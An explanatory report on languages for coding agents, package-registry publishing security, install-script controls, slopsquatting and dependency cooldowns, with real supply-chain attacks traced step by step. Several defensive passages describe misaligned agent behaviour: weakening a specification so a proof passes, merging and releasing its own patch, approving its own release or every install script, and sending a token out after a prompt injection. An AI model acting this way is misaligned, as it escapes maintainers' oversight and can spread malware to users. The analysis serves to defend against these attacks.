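*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence on cost. It tested five models on the same 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for a total of 2,000 runs. Each agent could see all the tests and had up to 40 turns and ten minutes. The study counted output tokens, the pieces of text a model generates and its user pays for, and used a statistical model to compare languages on the same problem.

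Accuracy was mostly similar across languages, except that Google's Gemma was much less accurate in OCaml. The number of output tokens varied more. The table shows output tokens as a multiple of the Python figure for the three openly available models. Gemma's figures for Java and Rust don't differ significantly from its Python figure.

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
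| Qwen | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |

Agents spent many of the extra tokens on programs that didn't compile. Qwen typically needed one turn to find its first correct solution in Python and six in OCaml. Some agents wrote a Python version first, then translated it. Training data probably explains much of the difference between languages, since one large public collection of code has about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java but only 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. It can't explain everything, because two of the three models in the table also used significantly more tokens in Java than in Python.

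Yusuke Endoh, who helps develop Ruby, compared 13 languages by having Claude Code build a simplified version of Git. Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the fastest and cheapest, while statically typed languages took 1.4 to 2.6 times as long and cost correspondingly more, according to InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* (2026). A run cost $0.36 in Ruby and $0.74 in C, according to a summary on daily.dev. Adding a type checker to Python or Ruby made the work 1.6 to 3.2 times slower. Three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell.

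These results seem to be only weak evidence against static types, because Endoh's programs had only about 200 lines and the benchmark didn't measure whether anyone could maintain them. Types help most when a change in one file breaks another, which seldom happens in a program that small.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) measured how many of a company's commits were fixes to earlier code. While the company used Anthropic's Claude Opus, fixes made up 41.7% of TypeScript commits and 48.4% of Python commits. After it switched to a GLM model on its own machines, the shares rose to 63.3% and 86.8%. This suggests that a type checker catches some of a weaker model's mistakes before they reach the repository. However, neither gap between the languages was statistically significant on its own, and the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of language.

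Agents still struggle with large projects in every language. *LoLBench* (2026) tested 28 agents on long development tasks in large software systems, and the typical agent completed none of the tasks in six of the seven language groups. The best agent completed 32.0% of the Python tasks. The best results for Java, Go, Rust and C or C++ were between 11.1% and 14.3%, and no agent completed a TypeScript task. Ronacher had the opposite impression, that agents do much better in TypeScript than in Python. The benchmark results don't show which language suits agents better, because the Python and TypeScript tasks come from different projects and the Python tasks may be easier.

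### The claim for Elixir

Dashbit bases its case for Elixir on *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent. It tested more than 30 models on 3,920 problems, split about evenly among 20 languages, with one attempt per problem. In Elixir, 97.5% of the problems were solved by at least one model, the highest share for any language. Claude Opus 4 scored 80.3% in Elixir, 40.3% in Python and 52.4% on average.

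The problems differed between languages, though. An AI system produced them from existing code, and for 14 of the languages, including Elixir, Chou and colleagues translated problems from another language. To remove easy problems, they had a smaller model try each one ten times and discarded those it always solved. This model was weak in less common languages, so it failed some easy problems there, and those stayed in the test. Chou and colleagues give this as the likely reason leading models score better in such languages.

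Results from very small models support that explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which can't have learned much Elixir, solved 35.4% of the Elixir problems and 10.3% of all problems. But the filter may not account for the whole lead. The Julia problems were also translated from Python and went through the same filter, yet Claude Opus 4 scored only 55.5% on them. Elixir's clear documentation and stability may have helped, but the study didn't test either.

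The study also didn't test agents, which can run their code and correct it. When Endoh tried Elixir twice on the Git task, the runs cost $0.71 and $1.20, two to three times as much as Ruby. Two runs are weak evidence, but they don't support the claim that Elixir is the best language for agents.

### Guarantees about code that no person has read

Mark Seemann argues in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026) that if people stop reading most code, what a compiler or proof checker can verify matters more than how efficiently an agent writes it. He recommends building as many checks as possible into a language for AI, even ones that human programmers would find inconvenient.

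Memory safety is the most widely available of these guarantees. In C, a program that writes an eleventh item into a list with room for ten may overwrite whatever is stored next to it, and attackers use such errors to take control of programs. A memory-safe language prevents this either by refusing to compile the code or by stopping the program when the error occurs. This protection works even if nobody reads the code, but it relies on the compiler being correct. It also doesn't cover libraries written in C or the parts of a Rust program marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of the checks. Those markers at least give a reviewer a short list of places to read.

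Memory safety doesn't restrict what a program does with data it is allowed to access. A memory-safe program can still send a password file to a stranger, delete a customer's records, or mark a coupon as used too early.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes how to extend any typed language with an instruction that calls an AI model to write part of the program. The programmer supplies a prompt, a list of the definitions the new code may use, and the type of result it must return. The system then type-checks the generated code, so a richer type system can rule out more of what the model might write. If the model fails to produce a valid program, the instruction returns nothing. The generated code may call the model again, but only to a fixed depth.

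The study proves that every guarantee of the original type system still holds in the extended language. The proof replaces each request to the model with the code that the model returned. This leaves an ordinary program in the original language, so the original guarantees apply. The proof doesn't depend on the model's competence or intentions. If the original types track access to the network, for example, generated code can't gain that access unnoticed. But if they record only that a result is text, the model can return any text.

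*Agents as Software* (2026) distinguishes agents that act fairly freely from agents that only write code, which acts on their behalf after formal verification. Most coding agents today are of the first kind. The type guarantee covers only code that has passed the check, and an agent with command-line access can also delete a file directly, using a command that is never type-checked.

Machine-checked proofs can give the strongest assurance that an agent's code is correct. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and the agent writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker, which can be a fairly small program, then verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the agent or read its proof. The proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody would have thought to test.

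But someone still has to read the specification. Suppose it requires a sorting function to return a list in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, because the specification doesn't say that the result must contain the original items. Seemann similarly points out that no language can detect when a developer has misunderstood the requirements. A proof also relies on assumptions about the compiler, the operating system and the hardware, and an attacker can look for a case where one of them is false.

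An agent that can edit the specification could also make a difficult proof easy by weakening what it has to prove. Python's contribution rules already forbid weakening tests to make code pass. A project could similarly protect its specification by keeping it in a file that the agent can't change and having a person approve every edit.

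## How package registries check who published a package

Even a library with a machine-checked proof is dangerous to install if an attacker can upload a different file under its name, so package registries check who publishes each release. npm, PyPI and crates.io (the Rust registry) have all tightened that check since 2023, mainly because attackers were stealing maintainers' credentials. Most of the new rules apply in the same way whether a person or a coding agent publishes the release.

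### From source code to registry

A maintainer publishes a release by packing the code into an archive and uploading it with a command such as npm publish or cargo publish. The registry stores the archive under the package's name and a new version number. It doesn't build the archive from the project's public repository, so the two can differ. In the xz attack of 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious build instructions in the release archives and left them out of the repository. A reviewer who read the whole Git history would have missed them, as Holterhoff explains. According to Rust Blog's *crates.io* (2026), crates.io now displays the exact files that Cargo, Rust's package manager, will download, which makes such differences easier to find.

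The registry also has to check who is uploading a package. For years the usual proof was an API token, a long string of characters that works like a password. Maintainers kept tokens on their laptops or in the settings of a build service. Bieniek writes in *Trusted Publishing* that crates.io tokens often had no expiry date. Anyone who copies a token can publish from their own computer, and the release looks like an ordinary update to everyone who installs it.

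A stolen token endangers many people who have never heard of its owner, because packages depend on other packages. A typical npm project installs 500 to 1,000 packages, including indirect dependencies, according to Patch Day Alert's *What 14 days of TeamPCP told us about registry defense in 2026* (2026). In September 2025, an attacker phished the npm maintainer known as Qix and published malicious code 16 minutes after capturing the credentials. The affected packages were downloaded about 2.6 billion times a week.

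### Trusted publishing step by step

Trusted publishing replaces a stored token with a short-lived credential that the registry issues to a verified build system. PyPI introduced it in 2023. Bieniek's *crates.io* (2025) announced the Rust version in July 2025 and credited PyPI with the idea. npm followed on 31 July, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025).

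The build system is usually GitHub Actions, which runs a project's automated jobs on a fresh machine. A workflow file in the repository lists the steps of each job. A release then works like this:

1. A maintainer stores a rule at the registry that names the repository and the workflow allowed to publish the package. The rule can also name an environment, a GitHub setting that can make a job wait for a person's approval.
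2. When a release starts, the job asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a signed statement of which repository and workflow the job belongs to, in a standard format called OpenID Connect (OIDC).
3. The job sends the statement to the registry, which verifies GitHub's signature and compares the details with the stored rule. An npm package can have several rules, and the job has to match only one, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).
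4. If the details match, the registry issues a credential for the upload. On crates.io it typically lasts less than an hour, according to the design document, *Security Improvements for CI Publishing to crates.io*.
5. The job uploads the archive. On npm it also attaches a signed provenance record, which names the repository, the commit and the workflow and includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the archive.

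Once a package uses trusted publishing and its maintainer has deleted the old tokens, a thief who searches the maintainer's laptop finds no token for that package. Many projects haven't switched. At the end of 2025, trusted publishing accounted for just over 20% of file uploads to PyPI, and 17% of uploads had a signed record, according to Holterhoff. Trusted publishing at first took more effort to set up on crates.io than on PyPI. Willison (2025) noted that maintainers had to upload a new crate's first release by hand, while PyPI let them store the rule in advance.

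### What the provenance record proves

The record proves that an archive came from a particular workflow run on a particular commit. If someone alters the archive afterwards, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the record. An investigator can also trace a bad release directly to the code and build job behind it.

Trusted publishing doesn't prove that a package's code is safe, or that anyone read it or approved its release. Holterhoff gives the example of xz, where Jia Tan signed the malicious archives as a maintainer, so trusted publishing would have correctly certified that they came from the project's authorised release process.

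If a package's releases have included provenance for a year and a new version lacks it, someone may have published that version with a stolen token. pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, detects this kind of weakening between releases. Attackers do look for older ways to publish. When they compromised Axios, a popular JavaScript package, in March 2026, one of the gaps was a release workflow for an old version that the project had never moved to trusted publishing, according to Patch Day Alert.

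### The Shai-Hulud worm

Shai-Hulud was the first worm, or self-copying malicious program, to spread through npm. Researchers reported it on 14 September 2025. The attackers phished maintainers, then used the stolen tokens to publish infected versions of real packages. Each contained a script that npm ran automatically after installation. The script searched the developer's computer for more tokens, and the worm used those to infect the packages that developer maintained. GitHub removed more than 500 packages. A new version in November ran its script before installation and reached over 700 packages and 25,000 repositories.

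npm's identity check failed because npm accepted a token as proof that the maintainer was publishing. Trusted publishing would have left the worm fewer tokens to find. Requiring a person to confirm each release would have stopped the worm from spreading unattended, even with a valid token.

In the spring of 2026, a variant called Mini Shai-Hulud got past trusted publishing as well. On 11 May, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. They then infected about 170 npm packages and, for the first time in this series of attacks, packages on PyPI.

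According to Patch Day Alert, the attackers exploited a TanStack workflow that GitHub ran with the project's own permissions even when a stranger's pull request had triggered it. They used it to plant files in a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse. When a real release job loaded the cache, their code copied the identity token from the job's memory. npm then issued a publishing credential, as its rules required, and the malicious releases had valid provenance. Patch Day Alert describes this as the first known npm malware with a genuine provenance record. When GitHub launched trusted publishing for npm, it said the credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused".

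In this case every identity check passed. Requiring a person to approve each release would probably have stopped these if they were unexpected. If the attackers' code had been part of an expected release, the maintainer would have had to spot it in the finished archive.

### npm's limits on tokens and unattended releases

GitHub, which runs npm, began withdrawing long-lived tokens soon after the first outbreak. On 5 November 2025 it stopped issuing npm's old "classic" tokens and set a 90-day maximum lifetime for newer tokens that can publish packages, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025). On 9 December it revoked the remaining classic tokens, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). Developers who log in by hand now get a two-hour session.

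Build systems could still use a newer type of token that skips two-factor authentication (2FA), the extra proof of identity from a phone or security key. Until the summer of 2026, a thief with a leaked token of this type could create more tokens or add a new maintainer to a package. According to Nesbitt (2026), after another attack in the style of Shai-Hulud, npm in May cancelled all such tokens that could publish packages, and projects had to create replacements. On 31 July npm began to require a 2FA check for changes to tokens, maintainers and trusted publishing rules (GitHub, *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026).

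With staged publishing, which npm made generally available on 22 May 2026, the build system uploads the finished archive to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer passes a 2FA check and approves it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) calls this "proof of presence" and recommends combining it with trusted publishing. Since September, npm has kept the approval button disabled until it finishes scanning the archive for malware.

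Staging is optional, but by default a trusted publishing rule only allows a job to stage a release. The maintainer has to opt in before the job can publish directly. Projects that still need tokens can now choose stage-only ones. GitHub plans to end direct publishing in January 2027 for tokens that skip 2FA, according to its *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026).

Whoever holds a stage-only token can still mark versions as deprecated and move the labels that determine which version npm installs by default. A thief couldn't release new code with it, but could steer users away from a safe version towards an older one with a known flaw. The arrayref attackers did something similar on crates.io, using warnings about old versions to push users towards a malicious new one.

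### The arrayref compromise

arrayref is a small Rust crate for handling lists, and many larger projects include it without their users knowing. McCarthy and Read (2026), in *Rust Supply Chain Attack on arrayref*, found it in three-quarters of the computing environments that had any Rust code. Likhith (2026), in *Rust Supply-Chain Attack*, reconstructed the attack on it from the registry's logs.

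On 20 August 2026, at 01:17 UTC, someone opened a GitHub account called dtolney, one letter different from dtolnay, the account of the well-known Rust developer who wrote the package proc-macro2. The impostor published an exact copy of that package as proc-macro1, giving the new package a harmless first release. At 07:11 the impostor added a build script, a program that Cargo runs while compiling. The script downloaded another program from the attackers' server and started it.

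Four minutes later the attackers used the real owner's account to publish version 0.3.10 of arrayref. They changed none of its code and only added a dependency on proc-macro1, the package's first new dependency in ten years.

Within 40 seconds the attackers had also "yanked" the five previous versions, marking them as withdrawn. Projects that already use a yanked version can keep using it, but Cargo prints a warning that suggests an update. Developers who followed this advice got the malicious version, and the person who reported the attack said it had reached them this way. The attackers then did the same to two more of the owner's crates.

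Anyone who compiled a project containing arrayref 0.3.10 also ran the attackers' program, which stole saved browser logins and gave the attackers remote control of the computer, according to Wiz's *arrayref and other rust crates hijacked in supply chain attack* (2026). The Rust security team deleted the version after 86 minutes. RustSec's *arrayref 0.3.10 was removed from crates.io due to a malicious dependency* (2026) reports 2,285 downloads, which was less than 10% of arrayref's traffic because most projects had a file that kept them on an older version.

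In the arrayref attack, the registry also accepted a credential as proof of the publisher's identity. Goregaokar (2026), in *Supply chain attack on arrayref*, wrote for the security team that the owner's computer or credentials were "likely compromised". Likhith found no commit or tag for version 0.3.10 in the project's repository and concluded that the attackers used a long-lived token or a stolen login session.

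crates.io already had a setting that could have blocked the token. Bieniek (2026), in *crates.io*, announced in January that owners could make trusted publishing the only way to release a crate, which disables uploads with ordinary tokens. But this is a weaker defence against someone who controls the owner's computer or login session, because they could presumably turn the setting off. People also sign in to crates.io through GitHub, so one stolen GitHub account can expose both the source code and the crate. The crates.io team accepted a proposal in May to separate the two, but the work is unfinished.

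Requiring approval on a separate device, as npm's staged publishing does, would have been a stronger barrier. To stop the lure too, the registry would have to require the same approval for yanking. A waiting period before installing new releases would also have helped, since the malicious version was available for less than an hour and a half. *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Cargo is adding this as an option.

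### Quarantine on PyPI

PyPI staff can quarantine a project before they are certain it is malicious. Quarantine stops people from installing the project but deletes nothing, so a mistaken report does less damage. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and dealt with two-thirds of them within four hours, according to Holterhoff. When attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a machine-learning package, in April 2026, PyPI's response took 42 minutes, according to Patch Day Alert.

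Even a few hours can be too slow for a popular package, as the LiteLLM attack showed. The system also relies on someone seeing the report. In September 2025 a researcher emailed PyPI about a campaign to steal publishing tokens, and the message sat in a spam folder for five days, according to PyPI (2025).

### Whether the risk has moved to the repository

In that campaign, attackers altered GitHub Actions workflows to send stored PyPI tokens to an outside server. PyPI cancelled the affected tokens. In the Hacker News discussion *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows*, one participant asked what would stop someone with that access from altering a trusted publishing workflow instead, to change the package before uploading it. Another answered "Nothing", but added that stealing a token is much easier.

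The problem this objection describes has since occurred at TanStack. In July 2026 Abby Kearns, who runs the software security company ActiveState, wrote that every consequential open-source compromise of the previous three months had shipped as an authorised release from a publisher that developers had good reason to trust.

A project that kept its publishing token in GitHub's settings was already exposed to anyone who could alter its workflows. Trusted publishing leaves that risk about the same, but removes the risk of someone stealing a long-lived token. It is a greater concern for a maintainer who used to publish by hand from a well-protected laptop, because moving releases to GitHub Actions gives attackers a new way in.

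The registries have responded by narrowing what a trusted workflow can do. crates.io refuses trusted publishing to jobs started by two risky triggers, one of which the TanStack attackers exploited. This probably wouldn't have stopped them, because they took the identity token from the real release job. *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* (Smith, 2026) reports that a new trusted publishing rule on npm now expires if nobody publishes with it within 48 hours. This prevents attackers from using a rule that a maintainer set up and forgot.

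Staged publishing protects packages more completely, because an attacker who controls the repository still needs a maintainer's approval to publish. The security company Socket also covers release approvals in its advice on stolen credentials, *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026).

### Releases made by agents

It is hard to find a publishing rule that a registry introduced because of coding agents. PyPI launched trusted publishing in 2023, before they were widely used, and GitHub describes its recent work as a response to attackers who steal secrets. Many of the thefts begin by deceiving a person. *a phishy case study* describes a fake PyPI site, pypj.org, that captured four accounts. In September 2026, *Be alert* (Harvey, 2026) warned that attackers were inviting owners of popular crates to video calls and asking them to install a supposedly missing audio codec.

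One of the attacks involved a coding agent. In April 2026, Mini Shai-Hulud infected four npm packages from the software company SAP. Its code changed Claude Code's settings in the repositories it could reach, so that it ran again whenever a developer opened one of them. It changed a common code editor's settings in the same way, so the attackers seem to have been interested in developers' tools generally.

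The rules still matter for agents because a prompt injection could make an agent send an attacker a publishing token stored on its user's computer. Trusted publishing removes the need to keep a token there.

If a maintainer lets an agent merge changes and start releases, the agent can merge its own patch and start the release workflow. The repository and workflow match the stored rule, so the registry issues a credential. The provenance record is accurate, but it doesn't show whether a person decided to publish. On PyPI and crates.io, the release is valid unless the maintainer has set up an approval step on GitHub. On npm, it waits in the queue by default, but is published immediately if the maintainer has enabled direct publishing. The token changes due in January won't prevent that.

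An agent that can operate its user's browser and read login codes on the same computer could approve its own release. A security key that someone has to touch would prevent this. A person might also approve a release without checking it, as Claude Code users often seem to do with permission prompts. Maintainers may take more care because releases are much rarer than those prompts, but that could change in a project whose agents publish several times a day.

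Since version 11.5, the package manager pnpm has treated a recorded approver from npm's staging queue as the strongest evidence that a release is trustworthy, according to Nesbitt. A release that an agent published directly would rank lower, even with valid provenance.

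## How package managers decide what to install

Registries check who published a release. The package manager on a developer's computer, such as npm or pip, then decides which release to download and whether to run any of its code immediately. Since 2025 several package managers have stopped running install scripts without permission, or have begun to avoid releases that are less than a day old. Both changes help against attackers who take over popular packages, but help less against attackers who register package names that an AI model has invented.

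### From a requested name to running code

To add image resizing to a JavaScript program, a developer might type "npm install" and a package name. The developer probably got the name from documentation, a colleague or npm's website, which shows each package's download count and the date of its last update. A coding agent may simply take the name from its model's memory.

npm looks up the name and picks a version, normally the newest one within the range the project accepts. It does the same for everything that package depends on. If the project has a lockfile, which records the exact versions and fingerprints from an earlier installation, npm keeps to those. A reviewer might notice an unfamiliar package in the lockfile's changes, but many people skip that file because it is long and a program wrote it.

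npm then unpacks the archives. Until the summer of 2026 it also ran any install scripts they contained. A person watching might have wondered about a strange message or a long pause. An agent reads the output too, but mainly to find out whether the installation worked.

A package's ordinary code runs when a program loads it. A developer might not run the program until the day after installing the package, but an agent usually does within about a minute, because it runs the tests.

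### Names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model thousands of programming questions, collect the invented names and upload malware under them. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security described this attack in 2023. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the attack's name, "slopsquatting", to an April 2025 conversation about how registries' error logs could show which missing packages people try to install.

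The founding study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), tested 16 models on Python and JavaScript questions and collected 576,000 code samples. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. Spracklen and colleagues then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. An attacker can find the persistent names in advance and expect other users to receive them too.

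Those models are now several generations old. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer ones in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist, about the same as for commercial models in 2024. The rate for the one open model, from DeepSeek, was 4.8%. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach customers of several AI companies. The registries' rules already block some of these names.

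Small models still recommend nonexistent packages much more often than large ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended did not exist. Retrieval, which gives a model relevant reference text before it answers, cut this to 11.5%.

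None of these studies measured coding agents that can search a registry, and Churilov notes that looking up packages could eliminate the problem. If an agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the registry returns an error and the agent can look for the right name. But Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking whether a name exists is useless once an attacker has registered it. The agent would then have to consider the package's age, author and downloads.

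Confirmed attacks are rare. When Churilov checked the registries in November, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. One of the 25 had contained malware, which npm removed. At least 23 other names that the models suggest had hosted malware in the past. The study didn't count victims, so it can't show whether anyone installed malware on a model's advice. Churilov's list of the names that all five models invent was accidentally public for those six months, but people registered names on it no more often than the other invented names. Attackers probably gain more by stealing a maintainer's account, which gives them control of a package that thousands of projects already install.

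### Install scripts and npm 12

Some packages need to compile code or download a file that suits the user's computer, and install scripts do this automatically. They also let an attacker run code on a machine even if its owner never uses the package. The malicious Axios release of March 2026 added a dependency that Axios's own code never loaded. Jamie Magee (2026) explains in the proposal that led to npm's new default that the dependency existed only to run its install script. Python has the same problem. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found that 94.4% of the malicious PyPI packages it analysed attacked during installation, and 4.2% when a program imported them.

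npm's developers rejected a similar proposal in 2021 because it would have broken too much. By May 2026, when Magee tried again, npm was the last major JavaScript package manager that ran these scripts by default. The developers accepted the proposal in June and released npm 12 in July. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm 12 blocks three things unless the user allows them:

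- install scripts in dependencies, including the compilation that npm starts by itself when a package contains a file called binding.gyp
- dependencies that come directly from a Git repository
- dependencies that come from any other web address outside the registry

Attackers had already hidden malware commands in binding.gyp, where scanners that looked only for declared scripts missed them, according to *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026). GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that Git dependencies were also risky because their settings could replace the Git program, even for users who had turned scripts off.

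npm 12 skips a blocked script, prints a warning and finishes the installation. A stricter setting makes it stop with an error. Some packages that need compiling, such as the image library sharp, then install without complaint but fail when the program loads them.

This default would have stopped the install script in at least one large attack a few weeks earlier. In June, attackers used a former contributor's credentials to add a malicious dependency with an install script to 144 packages from Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, according to Douglas (2026) in *Cloud Native Digest*.

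However, npm 12 doesn't check a package's ordinary code. An attacker can move the malware there, and it will run when the program loads the package. This delays the malware by a day if a developer waits that long to use the package, but hardly at all if an agent runs the tests straight after installing it. npm's settings also can't block attacks through other package managers, such as the arrayref attack, which used a Cargo build script.

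### Whether an agent can approve a script itself

Each npm project keeps its script approvals in package.json, the file that lists its dependencies. The command "npm approve-scripts sharp" approves only the installed version of sharp, so the next version needs a new approval. Using "--all" instead of a package name approves every pending script, except those from packages someone has explicitly denied.

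An agent can run this command. npm's documentation doesn't describe a password or any other check that a person is present, and agents often edit package.json. An agent might approve a script just to fix an error. If the sharp package fails to load, for example, the quickest fix is to approve its script and reinstall it.

pnpm is slightly stricter. Outside automated build systems, its approval command needs an interactive terminal if the user doesn't name any packages. It doesn't need one if the user names them or adds "--all", so an agent only has to name the package it wants. Some developers are already automating the decision. Socket's *allow-scripts-bot* page describes a tool, itself written by an AI agent, that sorts install scripts into safe and suspicious and can write the safe ones into the approval list.

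Letting an agent approve packages itself weakens the protection but doesn't remove it. If the agent approves only the two or three packages that need compiling, malware in the hundreds of other dependencies still can't run during installation. The greater danger is an agent that uses "--all" habitually or because an injected instruction told it to. A reviewer would see the new approvals in the patch, but only after the scripts had run on the developer's machine. To prevent this, the agent's vendor could require the user's consent before the agent runs approval commands or edits the approval list in package.json, or a sandbox could make the list read-only.

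People may not judge the scripts well either. Gooding points out that npm shows the command each script runs, but not which files it reads or which addresses it contacts. In the discussion of Magee's proposal, one developer noted that an approved script can download a program from a fixed address, where the owner can later replace it, and wanted each approval to cover the exact script file. Magee replied that people would then have to review every script again after every update, and would start approving them without reading.

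### Filters for known malware

A package manager can also refuse packages flagged as malicious. Composer, the package manager for PHP, has done this by default since version 2.10, using a list from the security company Aikido. Older versions lack the filter, and users of newer ones can turn it off. The hosting service Private Packagist therefore refuses to serve flagged files to any version, according to Douglas. This also protects against an agent that changes its user's settings, as long as the agent doesn't download the package from somewhere else.

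The filter depends on someone finding the malware first, and automated scanners do much of that work. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that examined 91,949 PyPI packages in 37 days. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, few enough for a person to check.

The system functions a package uses don't reliably show whether it is malicious. Malicious and harmless packages both send web requests and start other programs, as *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) explains, so a scanner has to infer what the author intended. A registry that automatically blocked every suspicious release would sometimes block a legitimate one, possibly an urgent security fix.

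### How much a waiting period stops

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes a package manager ignore any release younger than a set age. If a release contains malware and the registry removes it during the cooldown, users who waited never install it. pnpm has had a one-day cooldown by default since version 11, and npm offers an optional cooldown.

In July 2025, GitHub added a waiting period to Dependabot, a service that proposes dependency updates to projects. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted the waiting period by the end of April 2026. The most common choice was seven days. Many projects added the setting because a security checking tool warned them it was missing.

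A waiting period stops only the malicious releases that people or scanners catch before it ends. The table applies this to five well-known attacks. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* gives the times for Axios and Nx, a set of JavaScript build tools.

| Attack | Time before detection or removal | One-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrayref (2026) | 86 minutes | Stops it | Stops it |
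| Axios (2026) | About 3 hours | Stops it | Stops it |
| Nx (2025) | About 4 hours | Stops it | Stops it |
| LiteLLM (2026) | A few hours | Stops it | Stops it |
| xz (2024) | About 5 weeks | Fails | Fails |

A one-day wait and a seven-day wait each stop four of the five attacks in the table. The longer wait would help only against an attack that took between one and seven days to find, and none of the five did.

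*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides a larger sample of 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used a maintainer's stolen credentials. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them (88%), and a seven-day wait could have stopped at most the other five.

William Woodruff had earlier examined ten attacks in *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) and found that a seven-day wait would have stopped eight of them and a 14-day wait nine. A seven-day wait does worse here than a one-day wait does in Santos-Grueiro's sample because Woodruff counted attacks rather than releases and included some that did not involve a package registry. Both samples leave out undiscovered attacks, so the true shares are probably lower.

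These calculations assume a strict wait. pnpm's default wait is loose, so it installs a newer release if no older one fits the project's range. An attacker who can withdraw the older versions, as the arrayref attackers did, could exploit this. In recent versions of pnpm, a wait that the user sets explicitly is strict.

A waiting period also does little against slopsquatting. An attacker can register an AI-invented package name months ahead, publish a harmless package and let it age. If the first release already contains malware, the malware may go unnoticed for a long time because hardly anyone installs the package.

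### Detection if everyone waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to install new releases first and discover any malware. If everyone waited, those discoveries would come later. *On dependency cooldowns* similarly argues that Woodruff's figures may not hold if waiting becomes normal.

The arrayref attack supports this objection, because someone who had received the malicious version reported it. But the PyPI scanner described above examined packages whether or not anyone was using them, so a universal wait would not slow it down. Maintainers can also notice a release they did not make. How well universal waiting would work depends on how many attacks only a user would notice, and no study cited here measures that.

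ActiveState's *Beyond dependency cooldowns* quotes a warning from Datadog that patient attackers may delay activating their malware until the waiting period is over. This would defeat a scanner that runs each package briefly and watches what it does, but a scanner that reads the code might still find the malware.

The free-rider essay recommends an upload queue in which the registry holds every release for a few days before distributing it. Meanwhile, scanners could examine the release and the registry could notify the package's maintainers. A stolen credential would be much less useful because the real maintainers could cancel the release. An agent also couldn't skip the delay by changing a setting, because the registry would enforce it. An agent can usually skip a delay set in the project's settings, because npm lets whoever types a command override them.

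### The cost of late security fixes

A waiting period delays good releases as well as bad ones. Suppose a project's dependencies publish ten security fixes a year. A seven-day wait could leave the project running code with a publicly known flaw for up to 70 extra days a year, compared with up to ten for a one-day wait. The delay is dangerous because attackers can study a published fix to learn how the flaw works.

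Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* makes this objection and adds that a release's age is weak evidence of its safety. Sonatype sells software supply-chain security, so it benefits when people want more than a free setting, but it is right about the delay.

A project can avoid delaying urgent fixes by exempting them from the wait, as *Patch fast let it bake* recommends for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. npm 12 warns the user when a wait blocks a security fix and lets projects exclude particular packages. An excluded package loses the protection entirely, though, so permanently excluding a popular package would be a bad idea. Many projects already take far longer than a week to install fixes, so a wait would add little to their delay. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers left a large share of Dependabot's security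 updates unmerged.

Waiting one day before installing a new release seems a reasonable default without exemptions, since it would have stopped most known attacks that used stolen credentials, with a seventh of the delay of a one-week wait. A week makes more sense for a project that installs urgent fixes separately.

### Registries of agent skills and MCP servers

Besides ordinary packages, agents also install skills and MCP servers, both of which now have public registries. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs them for a task. An MCP server gives the agent outside tools.

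The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, checks that a publisher controls the name it uses. It stores a description of each server and a link to its package, and relies on package registries such as npm and PyPI to scan the code. Some servers run only on their operator's machines, so those registries have no package to scan and the operator can change the server at any time.

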